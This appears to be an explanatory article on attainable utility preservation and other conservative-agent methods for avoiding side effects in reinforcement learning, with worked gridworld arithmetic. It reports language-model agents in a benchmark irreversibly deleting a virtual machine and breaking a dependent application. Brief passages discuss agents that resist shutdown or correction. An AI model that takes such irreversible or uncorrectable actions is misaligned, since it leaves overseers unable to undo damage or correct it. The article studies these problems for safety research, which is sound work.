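# Conservative Agents and Auxiliary-Reward Penalties for Avoiding Side Effects

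## Rewards, values and side effects

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Its designers write the reward function, the rule that scores events. If they leave something out, the agent can do damage while pursuing a high score, and some of that damage remains after the designers correct the rule. One proposed remedy is a conservative agent, which pursues its current reward while staying able to pursue others, in the hope that it also stays able to pursue the correct one. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the main version of this idea, attainable utility preservation (AUP). AUP subtracts from the reward a penalty for changing how well the agent could do at a set of other goals.

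### The Markov decision process

Nearly all the work on this subject uses the same mathematical model of an agent and its surroundings, the Markov decision process (MDP). It has five parts:

- a set of states, each a complete description of the world at one moment (where a robot stands, whether a vase is whole);
- a set of actions;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state once the agent takes an action in the current one;
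- a reward function R, which gives a number for each action in each state;
- a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they are.

"Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Suppose a robot stands three squares from a door and earns a reward of 1 on the step that reaches it. The policy "always go straight" then earns rewards of 0, 0 and 1.

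Discounting multiplies a reward that arrives k steps from now by γ to the power k. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 per step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. γ therefore determines how far ahead the agent effectively looks. At 0.9, a reward loses half its weight in about seven steps. Turner and colleagues used a default of 0.996 in their experiments. At that value, the same stream of rewards is worth 250, and a reward loses half its weight in about 173 steps.

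The optimal value V of a state is the most discounted reward that any policy could be expected to collect starting there. For the robot three steps from its door, V is 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. The action value Q belongs to a state and an action together: it is what the agent can expect if it takes that action now and behaves optimally ever after. In symbols,

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected V of the next state).

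A step towards the door has a Q of 0.81. A step sideways leaves the robot four steps away, where V is 0.729, so the step's Q is 0.9 × 0.729, or about 0.656. V is always the largest Q among the available actions, and an optimal policy always takes the action with the largest Q.

Both numbers depend on the reward function as well as the state. Suppose a second reward function gives 1 per step for as long as a vase in the room stays whole. V is then 10 while the robot can leave the vase alone and 0 once the vase is broken. Under the door reward, the vase doesn't affect V. Turner and colleagues call the optimal value under a given reward function its attainable utility, and their method tracks several of these values at once.

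An agent seldom knows these values at the start. Q-learning, used in many of this field's experiments, estimates them in a table with one entry for each state-action pair. After each step, it moves the entry for the previous state and the action taken there part of the way towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest entry for the new state. With enough exploration, the table converges to the true Q.

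Work on side effects also needs an action that does nothing, called the no-op and usually written ∅. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that time step. For the robot near its door, the no-op has a Q of 0.729, because the reward comes one step later. In a gridworld, a toy environment made of squares, the no-op is one more action beside up, down, left and right. It is harder to define outside such environments, as Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, acknowledged on the podcast AXRP. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot carrying a heavy box. If the robot suddenly stops, the result may be far from passive.

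### The vase and the omelette

A side effect is a disruption of the environment that the task did not require. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with two cases. In one, an agent has to get from A to B as quickly as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, an agent has to make an omelette, which requires breaking some eggs.

Each agent, if it follows only its reward, breaks something it cannot restore. Only the broken vase counts as a side effect, because the first agent could have walked around it with a small delay, whereas nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs. Irreversibility alone therefore cannot be the test. A rule that the agent must always be able to return to its starting state would forbid the omelette, however large the reward for making it. For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues instead subtract a penalty for disruption from the reward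 and let the agent weigh the two.

The robot and door example shows how a penalty can discourage unnecessary damage while still allowing necessary damage. Suppose a vase stands on the first square of the straight path to the door, and the detour takes five steps instead of three. The straight path is worth 0.81 and the detour about 0.656, so the robot gains roughly 0.15 by breaking the vase. Suppose an omelette also gives a reward of 1 on the third step. This is worth 0.81 if the robot breaks eggs and 0 if it doesn't. A penalty of 0.3 for breaking either object, applied immediately, makes the detour the better route but still leaves the omelette worth cooking.

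The same calculation shows a weakness in the definition. If the way round the vase took forty extra steps, it would be worth about 0.01 to this robot, and a penalty of 0.3 would no longer protect the vase. Whether a task "requires" some damage depends partly on how much worse performance on the task the designers would accept to avoid it, and in the model the size of the penalty represents that judgement.

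Side effects aren't bad by definition, either. Amodei and colleagues expect them to be negative on average, because they disturb a status quo that may reflect what people prefer, but add that nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, build on the similar observation that people have already arranged most of the places an agent will work in to suit themselves. A random change to a kitchen is more likely to spoil it than to improve it. Much of the case for penalising change in general depends on this claim about places such as kitchens and offices, which is not a theorem about MDPs.

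### Why designers cannot list every harm

Designers can take points off for breaking the vase, and for any other harm they think of in advance. But Amodei and colleagues argue that many different harms are possible, and listing them all may not be feasible. A robot told to move a box across a room might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls.

A reward function does not protect anything it leaves out. If it omits the vase, it gives the same score whether the vase is whole or broken, and so, as Amodei and colleagues put it, "implicitly expresses indifference" to the vase. An optimal policy takes the higher-scoring option however small the margin, so the robot that prefers 0.81 to 0.656 would also prefer 0.81 to 0.8099. Because the score doesn't include the damage, a tiny gain on the task can lead the robot to cause major disruption.

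Several of these researchers see a link to the frame problem, a puzzle in artificial intelligence that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes posed in 1969. *The Frame Problem Today* (1986), an abstract for a workshop on the subject, describes it as the problem of "avoiding having to state what doesn't change when an action occurs." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two rules: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving an object gives it a new position. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden, a person would conclude that a blue object is now in the garden. In classical logic, it follows only that the object is in the garden, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. Reaching the common-sense conclusion requires a rule that moving leaves colour unchanged,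 and a full description needs similar rules for almost every pair of an action and a property. A modest world of 100 actions and 1,000 properties needs close to 100,000 such rules.

Logicians eventually found workable ways to state a default instead, namely that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence otherwise. For logic-based AI, the technical problem is now more or less solved. That solution does not carry over to rewards, because it concerns prediction. An agent can predict that the vase will break and still have no reason to walk round it. The reward function lacks a default about value, such as "leave things as they are unless the task calls for a change."

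Lindner and colleagues make the parallel exact by splitting the ideal reward into two parts, one for the task and one for how the agent should treat its environment regardless of the task. Designers get the task part roughly right, since the task is why they are building the agent. The environment part is much more prone to error because it has to cover everything else that could happen. Lindner and colleagues regard a general penalty for large changes as a coarse approximation to the environment part.

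How coarse a penalty on change is depends on which differences the designers' description of the world counts as changes. In the philosophical debate over the frame problem, Jerry Fodor asked what entitles anyone to assume that most actions leave most things as they were. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle at a time when his fridge is switched on, so switching the fridge on or off changes whether every particle in the universe is a fridgeon. People leave fridgeons out of their descriptions of the world by judgement, and no formula makes that choice for them. Amodei and colleagues raise a more practical version of the worry, in which a spinning fan is either a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on how the designers represent the state.

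### Damage during learning and damage from the best policy

Agents also break things because they are still learning. To find out which actions lead to high reward, an agent has to try some whose results it cannot foresee. The cleaning robot that Amodei and colleagues use as their running example should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Common exploration methods do not prevent such accidents, since they pick some actions at random or assume that untried ones will turn out well. A large literature on safe exploration addresses this problem, with methods that include training in simulation, starting from human demonstrations and keeping the agent within a region from which it can recover.

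In safe exploration problems, the reward may be correct. The robot's designers could have penalized electrical fires heavily, and the robot could still start one before learning to keep its mop away from outlets. More experience fixes this problem, provided the robot survives. But a robot with a perfect map and unlimited practice would still knock over the vase, because the best policy for its reward takes it through the vase. To separate the two cases, Lindner and colleagues ask which side effects would still occur if an oracle found the optimal policy for the given reward function. Those side effects come from the reward, and conservative agents are meant to prevent them.

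Turner and colleagues make the same distinction. They point out that a safe-exploration agent with a misspecified objective can avoid accidents during training and still learn an arbitrarily bad policy. Their own method has the opposite problem, because it doesn't prevent accidents during training. In their experiments, the agent acts at random for the first 4,000 of its 6,000 training episodes, which is harmless in a simulated grid but would be destructive in a room full of real vases. They expect the two kinds of technique to be compatible, and a physical robot would probably need both. In practice, designers also revise a reward over several rounds, which helps only if the damage from earlier rounds can be repaired.

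### A deleted virtual machine

Language models that operate software now face choices of this sort outside gridworlds. *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) simulates a software company in which models work through more than 18,000 tools, almost 17,000 of them for running services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The tools use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside services. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed nine of ten Azure tasks that called for one specific action, such as tagging or deleting a resource, but only one of seven harder tasks with a broader goal, such as repairing a broken web application.

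During the Azure tasks, GPT-5 also deleted a virtual machine by mistake, which cannot be undone. In another task, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues asked for a policy that forbids applications from logging in to a database with stored keys. GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 both switched off the keys, but neither rewrote the web application that depended on them, so it stopped working. In its closing summary, GPT-5 even recommended rewriting the application in future.

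These incidents fit the oracle test only loosely. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues call the deletion a mistake, so it may reflect poor judgement about the task more than faithful pursuit of a bad objective. GPT-5 was also following written instructions rather than maximising a reward function for Azure. However, the scoring has the gap that Amodei and colleagues described. It records only whether the model completed the Azure task, so losing a machine doesn't lower the score unless the task's own check depends on that machine.

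Esfandiarpoor and colleagues call for ways to limit side effects, such as human oversight, without taking actions away from the model. Removing dangerous tools would make the model fail some of the simple tasks in their benchmark, since these can require actions like deleting a virtual machine.

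## What it means for an agent to be conservative

Conservative agency limits side effects while leaving every action available. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that optimises the primary reward function its designers supply and preserves its ability to optimise a set of auxiliary reward functions. The auxiliary functions stand in for the correct reward function, which would express everything the designers want but is unknown to the agent.

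### Reward specification as a repeated game

Turner and colleagues treat writing a reward function as a game with many rounds. In each round, the designers supply a reward function, the agent works out and follows a policy for it, and the designers see what went wrong and correct the function. They judge the agent by its regret over the whole game, which is the reward that the best possible policy would have collected under the correct function from the start, minus the reward that the agent did collect.

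Suppose the robot is three steps from its door, with γ = 0.9 and a vase on the straight path. The correct reward function gives 1 for reaching the door and 1 for each step the vase is whole, but the designers left out the vase term. Under the correct function, the five-step detour is worth 0.656 + 10, or about 10.7, while the straight path is worth 0.81 because it breaks the vase on the first step. Taking the straight path therefore causes a regret of about 9.8, which no later correction can reduce.

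Now suppose there is no vase, and the designers' mistake sends the robot towards the wrong door. They notice after five steps, and the robot needs five more to walk back. It reaches the right door ten steps late and collects 0.28 instead of 0.81, a regret of about 0.53. Turner and colleagues draw the same contrast with a factory robot. Designers can tolerate it sometimes going to the wrong place, but if it wrecks expensive equipment or injures a worker, they can't undo the harm by correcting the reward function.

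### The argument and where it can fail

The case for conservative agents goes as follows:

1. The reward function that the designers supply may be wrong.
2. The designers can correct it later.
3. The correction is useless if the agent has already done irreversible damage.
4. Attainable utilities under different reward functions are correlated, so an action that lowers one tends to lower others.
5. An agent that preserves its attainable utility under many arbitrary reward functions will therefore tend to preserve it under the correct one.

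Calling a reward function wrong assumes that a correct one exists. Alexander Turner, the method's main author, expressed some doubt about this on the podcast AXRP, saying that the pursuit of an objective is not necessarily a good model of human goals. Sometimes, too, the supplied function is fine. If the vase is about to be thrown away, the robot that walks around it gives up 0.15 reward with no benefit.

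Correcting an agent later requires that its designers notice the mistake and that the agent let them fix it. An agent that hides in the factory to avoid being shut down keeps all its abilities, so a rule against losing abilities would not stop it. Turner acknowledged on AXRP that the method depends on the agent being open to correction. Otherwise, the agent would keep doing "some modest version of the imperfect thing indefinitely."

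The point about irreversible damage is useful only if the agent can put off irreversible choices until the correction comes. In Turner's counterexample, a tree-shaped world, the agent can't wait because it always moves forward and every fork permanently closes off some branches. The same difficulty arises in an emergency, when the agent must quickly make an irreversible choice and the right choice depends on what the designers really want. Turner expects side-effect methods in general to have a lot of trouble in such emergencies.

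The least obvious part of the argument is that attainable utilities are correlated, but everyday cases support this. A robot that is destroyed can't pursue any goal, and one that becomes faster can pursue most goals better. Spilled paint hinders every goal that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine hinders every goal that needs one of its products.

A small example shows the source and limits of the correlation. A robot stands in a hall between two rooms, and each room's door locks permanently once the robot enters. Each reward function assigns each room an independent random number between 0 and 1, which the robot earns on every step it spends there. If the robot is still in the hall when it receives a reward function, it can pick the better room, where the reward averages 2/3 per step. If it is already locked in a room, the average is 1/2. Entering a room early therefore lowers attainable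 utility on average. But a high reward in the left-hand room under one reward function is no evidence of a high reward there under another, so the correlation gives the robot a reason to stay in the hall but doesn't help it choose a room.

Turner said on AXRP that in 2019 there was no formal explanation of why an agent's ability to pursue random goals should track its ability to pursue the right one. The early evidence came from experiments, including a gridworld where five random reward functions were enough to prevent the side effect. The kind of reward function also matters. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, gave the example of a room full of gas, where people care about temperature and pressure but not about the position of each molecule. Random rewards based on molecule positions would measure changes that nobody minds. Turner replied that auxiliary rewards should have the same format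 as the useful part of the real objective, which probably means describing the world in terms of objects. Designers would then still have to supply some information about what matters.

The conclusion also uses the agent's abilities as a proxy for people's. As Filan pointed out, a broken vase is bad because its owner can no longer put it on the table, which has little to do with the robot's options. Turner's answer was partly practical, since designers know what actions the robot has, and a person's actions are much harder to specify. Turner added that if people can redirect the robot, and the robot can still do the right thing, there is a limit to how far their own prospects can fall. This argument breaks down when the robot and the people have different abilities. A robot that navigates by radar can smash the lights in a corridor without losing any abilities, even though the people who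 share the corridor need the lights to see. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes the step from random goals to the correct one as a hope, which seems accurate.

### What reversibility guarantees

For changes that the agent can undo, there is a guarantee that doesn't depend on correlation. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, proved it for any two states s and s′ that the agent can travel between, in both directions, with certainty and within k steps. If a reward function takes only values between 0 and 1, its attainable utility differs between s and s′ by at most

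(1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ).

To prove the bound, suppose the agent has moved from s to s′ and then receives a reward function for which s was the better place to be. At worst, it earns nothing during the k steps it takes to return to s, and then collects everything it could have collected from there before, discounted by γ^k. The move therefore reduces the agent's attainable utility by at most a fraction 1 − γ^k of its value at s. That value can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), the value of earning 1 on every step forever, so the loss is at most (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ). Swapping s and s′ gives the same limit for a gain.

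At γ = 0.9 and k = 5, γ^k is about 0.59, so the agent can lose at most 41% of a maximum utility of 10, or about 4.1. With an irreversible move, it could lose the full 10. At γ = 0.996, the default in the gridworld experiments, the most it can lose with k = 5 is about 5 out of 250, or 2%. The loss is never more than the value of k steps at full reward, so for a given k it is a smaller share of the maximum utility when γ is closer to 1.

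The bound holds for every reward function in the range, so it holds for the correct one even if nobody knows what that is. But it depends on scale. Suppose the correct function gives 0 to states in which someone is in severe pain and at least 0.99 to all others. Ordinary mistakes then reduce the total reward by at most 0.1. A loss of 4.1 is within the bound, but it means five steps of severe pain.

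Being able to return to the starting state is also a strong condition. If the state includes a clock on the wall, the agent can never return to an earlier state. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli note that irreversible dynamics often make it impossible to keep the starting state within reach. The theorem is a good reason to prefer actions that the agent can undo, but it doesn't establish which of a cook's irreversible actions are acceptable. The argument still needs the correlation between reward functions for that.

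### Acting before the objective is known

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, turned the repeated game into a problem that can be solved mathematically. A human knows the correct reward function, while an assistant has only a probability distribution over candidates. The assistant learns nothing about the correct function until the human announces all of it at a random time. After that, the assistant should follow an optimal policy for that function, so the remaining question is how it should act beforehand. An Uber driver without a passenger is in a similar position, and does well to wait near many likely passengers. The staff of an empty restaurant are too, and they prepare for a range of orders.

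The assistant's expected score turns out to have two parts. One is the reward it collects before the announcement, averaged over the candidate functions. The other is the attainable utility of the state it has reached by then, averaged in the same way. If the human has the same chance p of making the announcement at every step, the assistant can solve an ordinary MDP with the reward

R′(s) = (1 − p) × (average reward in s) + p × (average attainable utility from s)

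and the discount factor (1 − p)γ. This is a large simplification, since problems with hidden information are in general far harder to compute than MDPs.

Suppose the assistant thinks two reward functions are equally likely. One gives 1 per step while the vase is whole, and the other gives 1 per step while it is broken. The average reward is 0.5 per step either way, so an assistant that considered only average reward would be indifferent to whether the vase is broken. But breaking the vase is irreversible. While it is whole, the assistant can collect 10 over the next 10 steps under the first function, or 9 under the second, since breaking the vase takes a step. Once it is broken, the assistant can collect 0 under the first and 10 under the second. The average attainable utility is thus 9.5 with a whole vase and 5 with a broken one.

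At p = 0.1, R′ is 1.4 for the whole vase and 0.95 for the broken one, so the assistant has a reason to leave the vase alone until it learns more. At p = 0.01, the gap shrinks from 0.45 to 0.045, and a small gain elsewhere could justify breaking the vase. As the expected wait for the announcement grows without limit, only the average reward counts.

An equivalent version of R′ looks more like a side-effect penalty. It takes the average reward and subtracts p/(1 − p) times the shortfall in average attainable utility relative to some fixed policy, such as doing nothing. AUP has a similar form but uses the primary reward instead of the average reward. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli did not manage to derive AUP as a solution, and they also point out that the probability distribution over objectives is hard to specify.

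A more serious mismatch is that the assistant's score in this game goes up with any increase in its attainable utility, so it should acquire new abilities as well as keep the ones it has. Gaining abilities is safe in the model because the announcement comes regardless of what the assistant does. Outside the model, Turner and colleagues warn, a more powerful agent may prevent people from correcting it or wander too far away for them to reach. The theorem is therefore an argument for keeping existing options open, but not for AUP's penalty on gaining new ones.

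Their experiment gave mixed results. They drew 1,000 random objectives, revealed each one after ten steps, and compared an AUP agent with an ordinary one. The AUP agent scored higher on 78% of the objectives in a gridworld with a crate that can get stuck in a corner, but on only 49% in a gridworld with a pedestrian in the way. They were unsure why the results differed.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, had already studied a similar set-up with two tasks, the second unknown. Their agent earns extra reward for being able to reach any possible goal state afterwards. If it breaks the vase, it can't earn the reward for a later task of putting flowers in it. But this reward alone also gives the agent an incentive to take food away from a person who is eating, because once the food is gone, the agent can't complete any task that involves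 it. Krakovna and colleagues remove this incentive by ignoring future tasks that would have become impossible even if the agent had done nothing.

### How other cautious agents treat the vase

Several other methods are also meant to make agents cautious, and the example of the robot with a vase in its path shows how they differ. The conservative robot takes the detour if its penalty for breaking the vase is large enough.

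In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises its reward within fixed limits, such as never hitting a person. If the designers include a limit against breaking the vase, the robot goes round it even when the detour takes forty extra steps, whereas a conservative robot with a modest penalty would break it rather than take the detour. The constrained robot walks straight through the vase if the designers omit that limit.

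Robust optimisation starts from a set of possible reward functions. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) describes two versions. Maximin picks the policy with the best worst case. Minimax regret picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best policy for a given function. Suppose the set contains the door reward and two vase rewards, one for a whole vase and one for a broken one. A robot that never breaks the vase earns 0 under the broken-vase reward, while one that takes the detour to the door and then returns to smash the vase earns at least 0.656 under all three. Maximin therefore requires the robot to break the vase eventually. Minimax regret also favours the robot that returns, because it loses about 5 out of 10 under each vase reward, while one that never breaks the vase loses nearly all 10 under the broken-vase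 reward. Both criteria favour hedging because they fix the policy permanently. The conservative robot leaves the vase whole because it expects to learn more and can still break the vase then.

A quantilizer imitates trusted behaviour, with some selection for success. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) summarises the proposal by its researcher Jessica Taylor. The designers supply a distribution of actions, for example what human couriers would do, and the agent picks at random from the top few per cent as ranked by expected utility. Suppose one courier in 100 walks through the vase. Those couriers are the fastest, so they all belong to the top tenth and make up a tenth of it. A robot that picks from the top tenth breaks the vase 10% of the time, ten times the human rate. Taylor proved that the expected harm can't rise by more than that factor. The protection depends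 entirely on human habits, so if couriers usually broke vases, the robot would too. A conservative robot instead responds to how breaking the vase affects its options.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that is cautious about anything new. The agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models, or defers to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better. For any event that has never happened, such as a vase breaking, there is a possible model that matches the real world exactly, except that all reward stops forever once the event happens. Until a vase breaks, this model makes the same predictions as the true one, so no observation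 can count against it more than against the truth. If β is high enough, the model stays in the set, and the worst case for breaking a vase is that the agent never receives reward again.

Cohen and Hutter proved that the chance of the agent being the first to cause such an event is at most (1 − β) divided by the initial probability of that pessimistic model. If that probability is 0.001, keeping this bound below 10% requires a β above 0.9999. Nobody could run this idealised agent in a complex world, but it shows how the two kinds of caution differ. Once the mentor has broken one vase, the theorem no longer limits the risk to the others, while a conservative robot would still have a reason to spare them. A very pessimistic robot may also refuse to open a window that nobody has opened before, whereas a conservative robot can open it with little penalty because it can close it again.

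Maximising empowerment differs from conservative agency, though it sounds closest to it because both are about options. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) defines empowerment as the channel capacity from an agent's actions to what its sensors later register, or roughly how much the agent can reliably and perceptibly influence the world. If every action has one certain outcome and the agent can bring about eight distinguishable futures, its empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The paper compares this to the way people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open. A robot that maximised empowerment might well leave the vase intact, but it has no task, so it would walk to the door only if there were more options on the other side. It would also pick up any useful keys it passed. A conservative robot does its task, and AUP discourages it from taking the keys because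 the penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses.

Empowerment can also measure the wrong options. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, proved that an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment can choose to give them broad influence over irrelevant details instead of the means to achieve every goal they might have. For example, a panel of 20 decorative lamps, each with its own switch, offers 2^20 patterns, or 20 bits of empowerment, while a panel with four buttons that each complete a different chore offers only 2 bits. Attainable utility can avoid this mistake because designers choose its reward functions and can pick ones about chores. Using random reward functions over all states brings back part of the problem, because they give different rewards to states that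 differ only in which lamps are on.

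## How the auxiliary-reward penalty is computed

To build an AUP agent, designers supply the primary reward function R, a finite set of auxiliary reward functions R₁ to Rₙ, and a penalty weight λ. The set doesn't have to contain the correct reward function. The agent computes the optimal action values Q for each auxiliary function and uses them to calculate a penalty for every action.

### Penalty, scale and reward

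For an action a in a state s, Turner and colleagues define

Penalty(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, ∅)|.

Here Q₁(s, a) is the value of action a under R₁, and Q₁(s, ∅) is the value of the no-op. Their difference is how much the action changes the return the agent can expect under R₁, compared with doing nothing for one step (other baselines are possible). Because the penalty uses the absolute value, gains count as well as losses, and a gain under one function can't cancel a loss under another. The penalty for doing nothing is always zero.

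The agent then divides the penalty by

Scale(s) = Q₁(s, ∅) + … + Qₙ(s, ∅),

which is everything it could still achieve under the auxiliary functions, added together, after one step of doing nothing. This choice of scale requires positive auxiliary rewards. The reward that the agent actually maximises is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s).

An action that reduced every auxiliary value to zero would have a penalty equal to the scale, so it would reduce the agent's reward by exactly λ. An action that only lowers the auxiliary values can't reduce the reward by more than that, but an action that raises them can if those values are small to begin with.

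Replacing R with R_AUP leaves the states, actions and transitions unchanged, so the result is another MDP. An agent with a model of its world can solve it by ordinary planning.

### A worked example

Suppose a robot stands against the wall of a room, midway between corners A and B, which are each three steps away, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The robot has three auxiliary reward functions. The first gives a reward of 1 for each step that starts with a vase intact, the second gives 1 for each step that starts with the robot in A, and the third does the same for B. The vase function therefore still gives 1 for the step in which the vase breaks.

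A corner d steps away is worth 10 × 0.9^d, which is 7.29 at three steps. If the robot does nothing for one step, it is still three steps away, and the corner is worth 0.9 × 7.29 = 6.561. Moving towards A instead keeps A's value at 7.29 but reduces B's to 10 × 0.9^5 = 5.905, because the robot has used one step and is now four steps from B.

| | No-op | Step towards A | Same step, through the vase |
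|---|---|---|---|
| Q for the vase | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Q for corner A | 6.561 | 7.290 | 7.290 |
| Q for corner B | 6.561 | 5.905 | 5.905 |
| Penalty | 0 | 1.385 | 10.385 |
| Penalty / Scale | 0 | 0.060 | 0.449 |
| Cost at λ = 0.67 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.301 |

The scale is the sum of the no-op column, about 23.12. The step towards A gains 0.729 under one function and loses 0.656 under another, a total absolute change of about 1.39. Going through the vase causes the same changes plus a further loss of 9.

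Now the door is in corner A, the vase is on the first square of the straight path, and the five-step detour is the same as before. Without penalties, the robot breaks the vase, because the straight path is worth 0.81 and the detour 0.656.

On the straight path, the penalty is 0.30 for the first step and about 0.07 for each of the other two. Those two penalties are larger than the 0.04 in the table because breaking the vase has reduced the scale from about 23 to about 13, so a similar change is now a larger share of it. After discounting, the penalties total 0.42 and leave the straight path worth 0.39. Each of the detour's five steps has a penalty of about 0.04. These total 0.16 after discounting and leave the detour worth 0.50, so the robot goes around the vase. Once it reaches the door, it can stand still without penalty.

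In this room, the robot takes the detour for any λ between about 0.39 and 2.76. With a lower λ it breaks the vase, and with a higher one it stays where it started. The result also depends on the detour's length. If the shortest detour took seven steps, its value would be about 0.33 at λ = 0.67, and the robot would break the vase.

### Why harmless movement costs something

The robot is penalized for every step, even across an empty floor, because each step brings it closer to some places and takes it further from others. If the robot can move with certainty between the result of the action and the result of the no-op in one step, in either direction, the bound for reversible changes limits the change to 1 per auxiliary function. Turner added that if the functions take random values between 0 and 1, drawn from a continuous distribution, the average change is less than 1 but never zero. In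 the example, the harmless step has an average change of 1.385/3, or about 0.46.

Movement contributes less to the penalty as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.996, the penalty is about 0.002 for the harmless step and about 0.23 for the step through the vase, or 127 times as large. At γ = 0.9, the penalty for the step through the vase is only 7.5 times as large. Turner and colleagues likewise found that low values of γ led to large penalties for movement in their gridworlds.

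The worked example makes the problem easier in one respect, because designers who include an auxiliary reward for the vase must already have thought of the vase. In the gridworld experiments, each auxiliary function instead assigned a random number between 0 and 1 to every state. An agent with such functions still incurs a penalty for breaking a vase, because it can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole.

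Suppose the robot can reach 20 states with the vase whole and 20 with it broken, and γ is so close to 1 that travel time hardly matters. Attainable utility then depends on the best state within reach. The best of 40 random numbers averages 40/41, or 0.976, and the best of 20 averages 20/21, or 0.952. Breaking the vase lowers the robot's attainable utility by about 2.4% on average, which gives a penalty of about 0.016 at λ = 0.67. This penalty is small, but it is larger than the 0.008 of door reward that the robot loses at γ = 0.996 by taking the two extra steps of the detour.

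With random functions, the penalty is an estimate from a sample and would vary from one draw to another. Turner used Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, to bound the error. If all the Q-values are multiplied by 1 − γ, so that they lie between 0 and 1, the chance that the average change over n random functions differs from its expected value by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). For 30 functions, the chance of an error of 0.25 or more is below 5%. This holds for any number of states, but it is a loose, worst-case bound. Measuring an effect as small as 0.023 would require an error below 0.01, and guaranteeing that with the same confidence takes more than 18,000 functions. The inequality therefore can't explain why a handful were enough in a gridworld.

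### What survives rescaling

Attainable utility has no natural unit. Doubling a reward function doubles all its Q-values without changing which policy is best, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.996 multiplies the value of the intact vase by 25. If λ times the raw penalty were subtracted from the robot's reward in the example, each harmless step would reduce that reward by about 0.93 at λ = 0.67, so the robot would never walk three steps for a reward of 1. Dividing by the scale turns the penalty into a proportion and stops it from growing just because designers add more auxiliary functions.

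Turner and colleagues worked out which changes of unit don't affect the agent's behaviour. Suppose the designers multiply every auxiliary reward by the same positive number c and add a constant b. Each Q becomes cQ + b/(1 − γ). The constant cancels when the agent subtracts one Q from another, so the penalty is c times as large. If b is zero, the scale is also c times as large, so R_AUP doesn't change.

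However, b does not cancel in the scale, because the scale is a sum of Q-values, not differences. Adding 1 to all three auxiliary rewards in the example does not change their ranking of outcomes, but it adds 10 to each Q and raises the scale from 23.12 to 53.12. The penalty for going through the vase then falls from 0.30 to 0.13. Over the whole trip, the straight path is worth 0.64 and the detour 0.59, so the robot breaks the vase.

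Turner and colleagues also allow the scale to be the penalty of a mild reference action. This scale is computed from differences, so b cancels and R_AUP stays the same for any b and c. If the reference action were the harmless step towards A, the scale would be 1.385 and going through the vase would reduce the reward by 7.5λ, so λ would have to be much smaller. The reference action must also change at least one auxiliary value in every state to avoid division by zero.

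Neither scale corrects for differences in size between the auxiliary functions. If only corner A's reward were 100 times as large, the penalty would be 0.073 for a harmless step and 0.082 for a step through the vase. Breaking the vase would barely raise the penalty, because A would dominate both the penalty and the scale. Drawing every random function from the same range, as Turner and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

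Multiplying the primary reward by c changes the agent's behaviour unless the designers also multiply λ by c. If the reward for the door were 100 instead of 1, λ would have to be 67 for the robot to act as before. λ is the amount of primary reward that each unit of penalty cancels, so a value that works for one task may not work for another.

### Learning the values in tables

An agent that starts out knowing none of these Q-values can learn them by Q-learning. It keeps one table for each auxiliary function and one more for R_AUP. Suppose it takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. It then makes these updates:

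1. For each auxiliary function Rᵢ, it makes the usual Q-learning update, moving the entry Qᵢ(s, a) a fraction α of the way towards its target.
2. It computes R_AUP(s, a) from the current auxiliary tables.
3. It updates the entry for (s, a) in the AUP table in the same way, with R_AUP(s, a) as the reward.

A single step of experience updates every table, because the Q-learning target uses the value of the best action available in s′, whichever action the agent takes next. A robot that moves at random can therefore learn how well it could do at 30 goals without pursuing any of them.

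Turner and colleagues used 30 auxiliary functions by default, which makes 31 tables. The agent explored randomly for the first 4,000 episodes. For the remaining 2,000, it took the action with the highest AUP value 80% of the time and a random action otherwise. Turner and colleagues set α to 1, so each update completely replaced the old entry.

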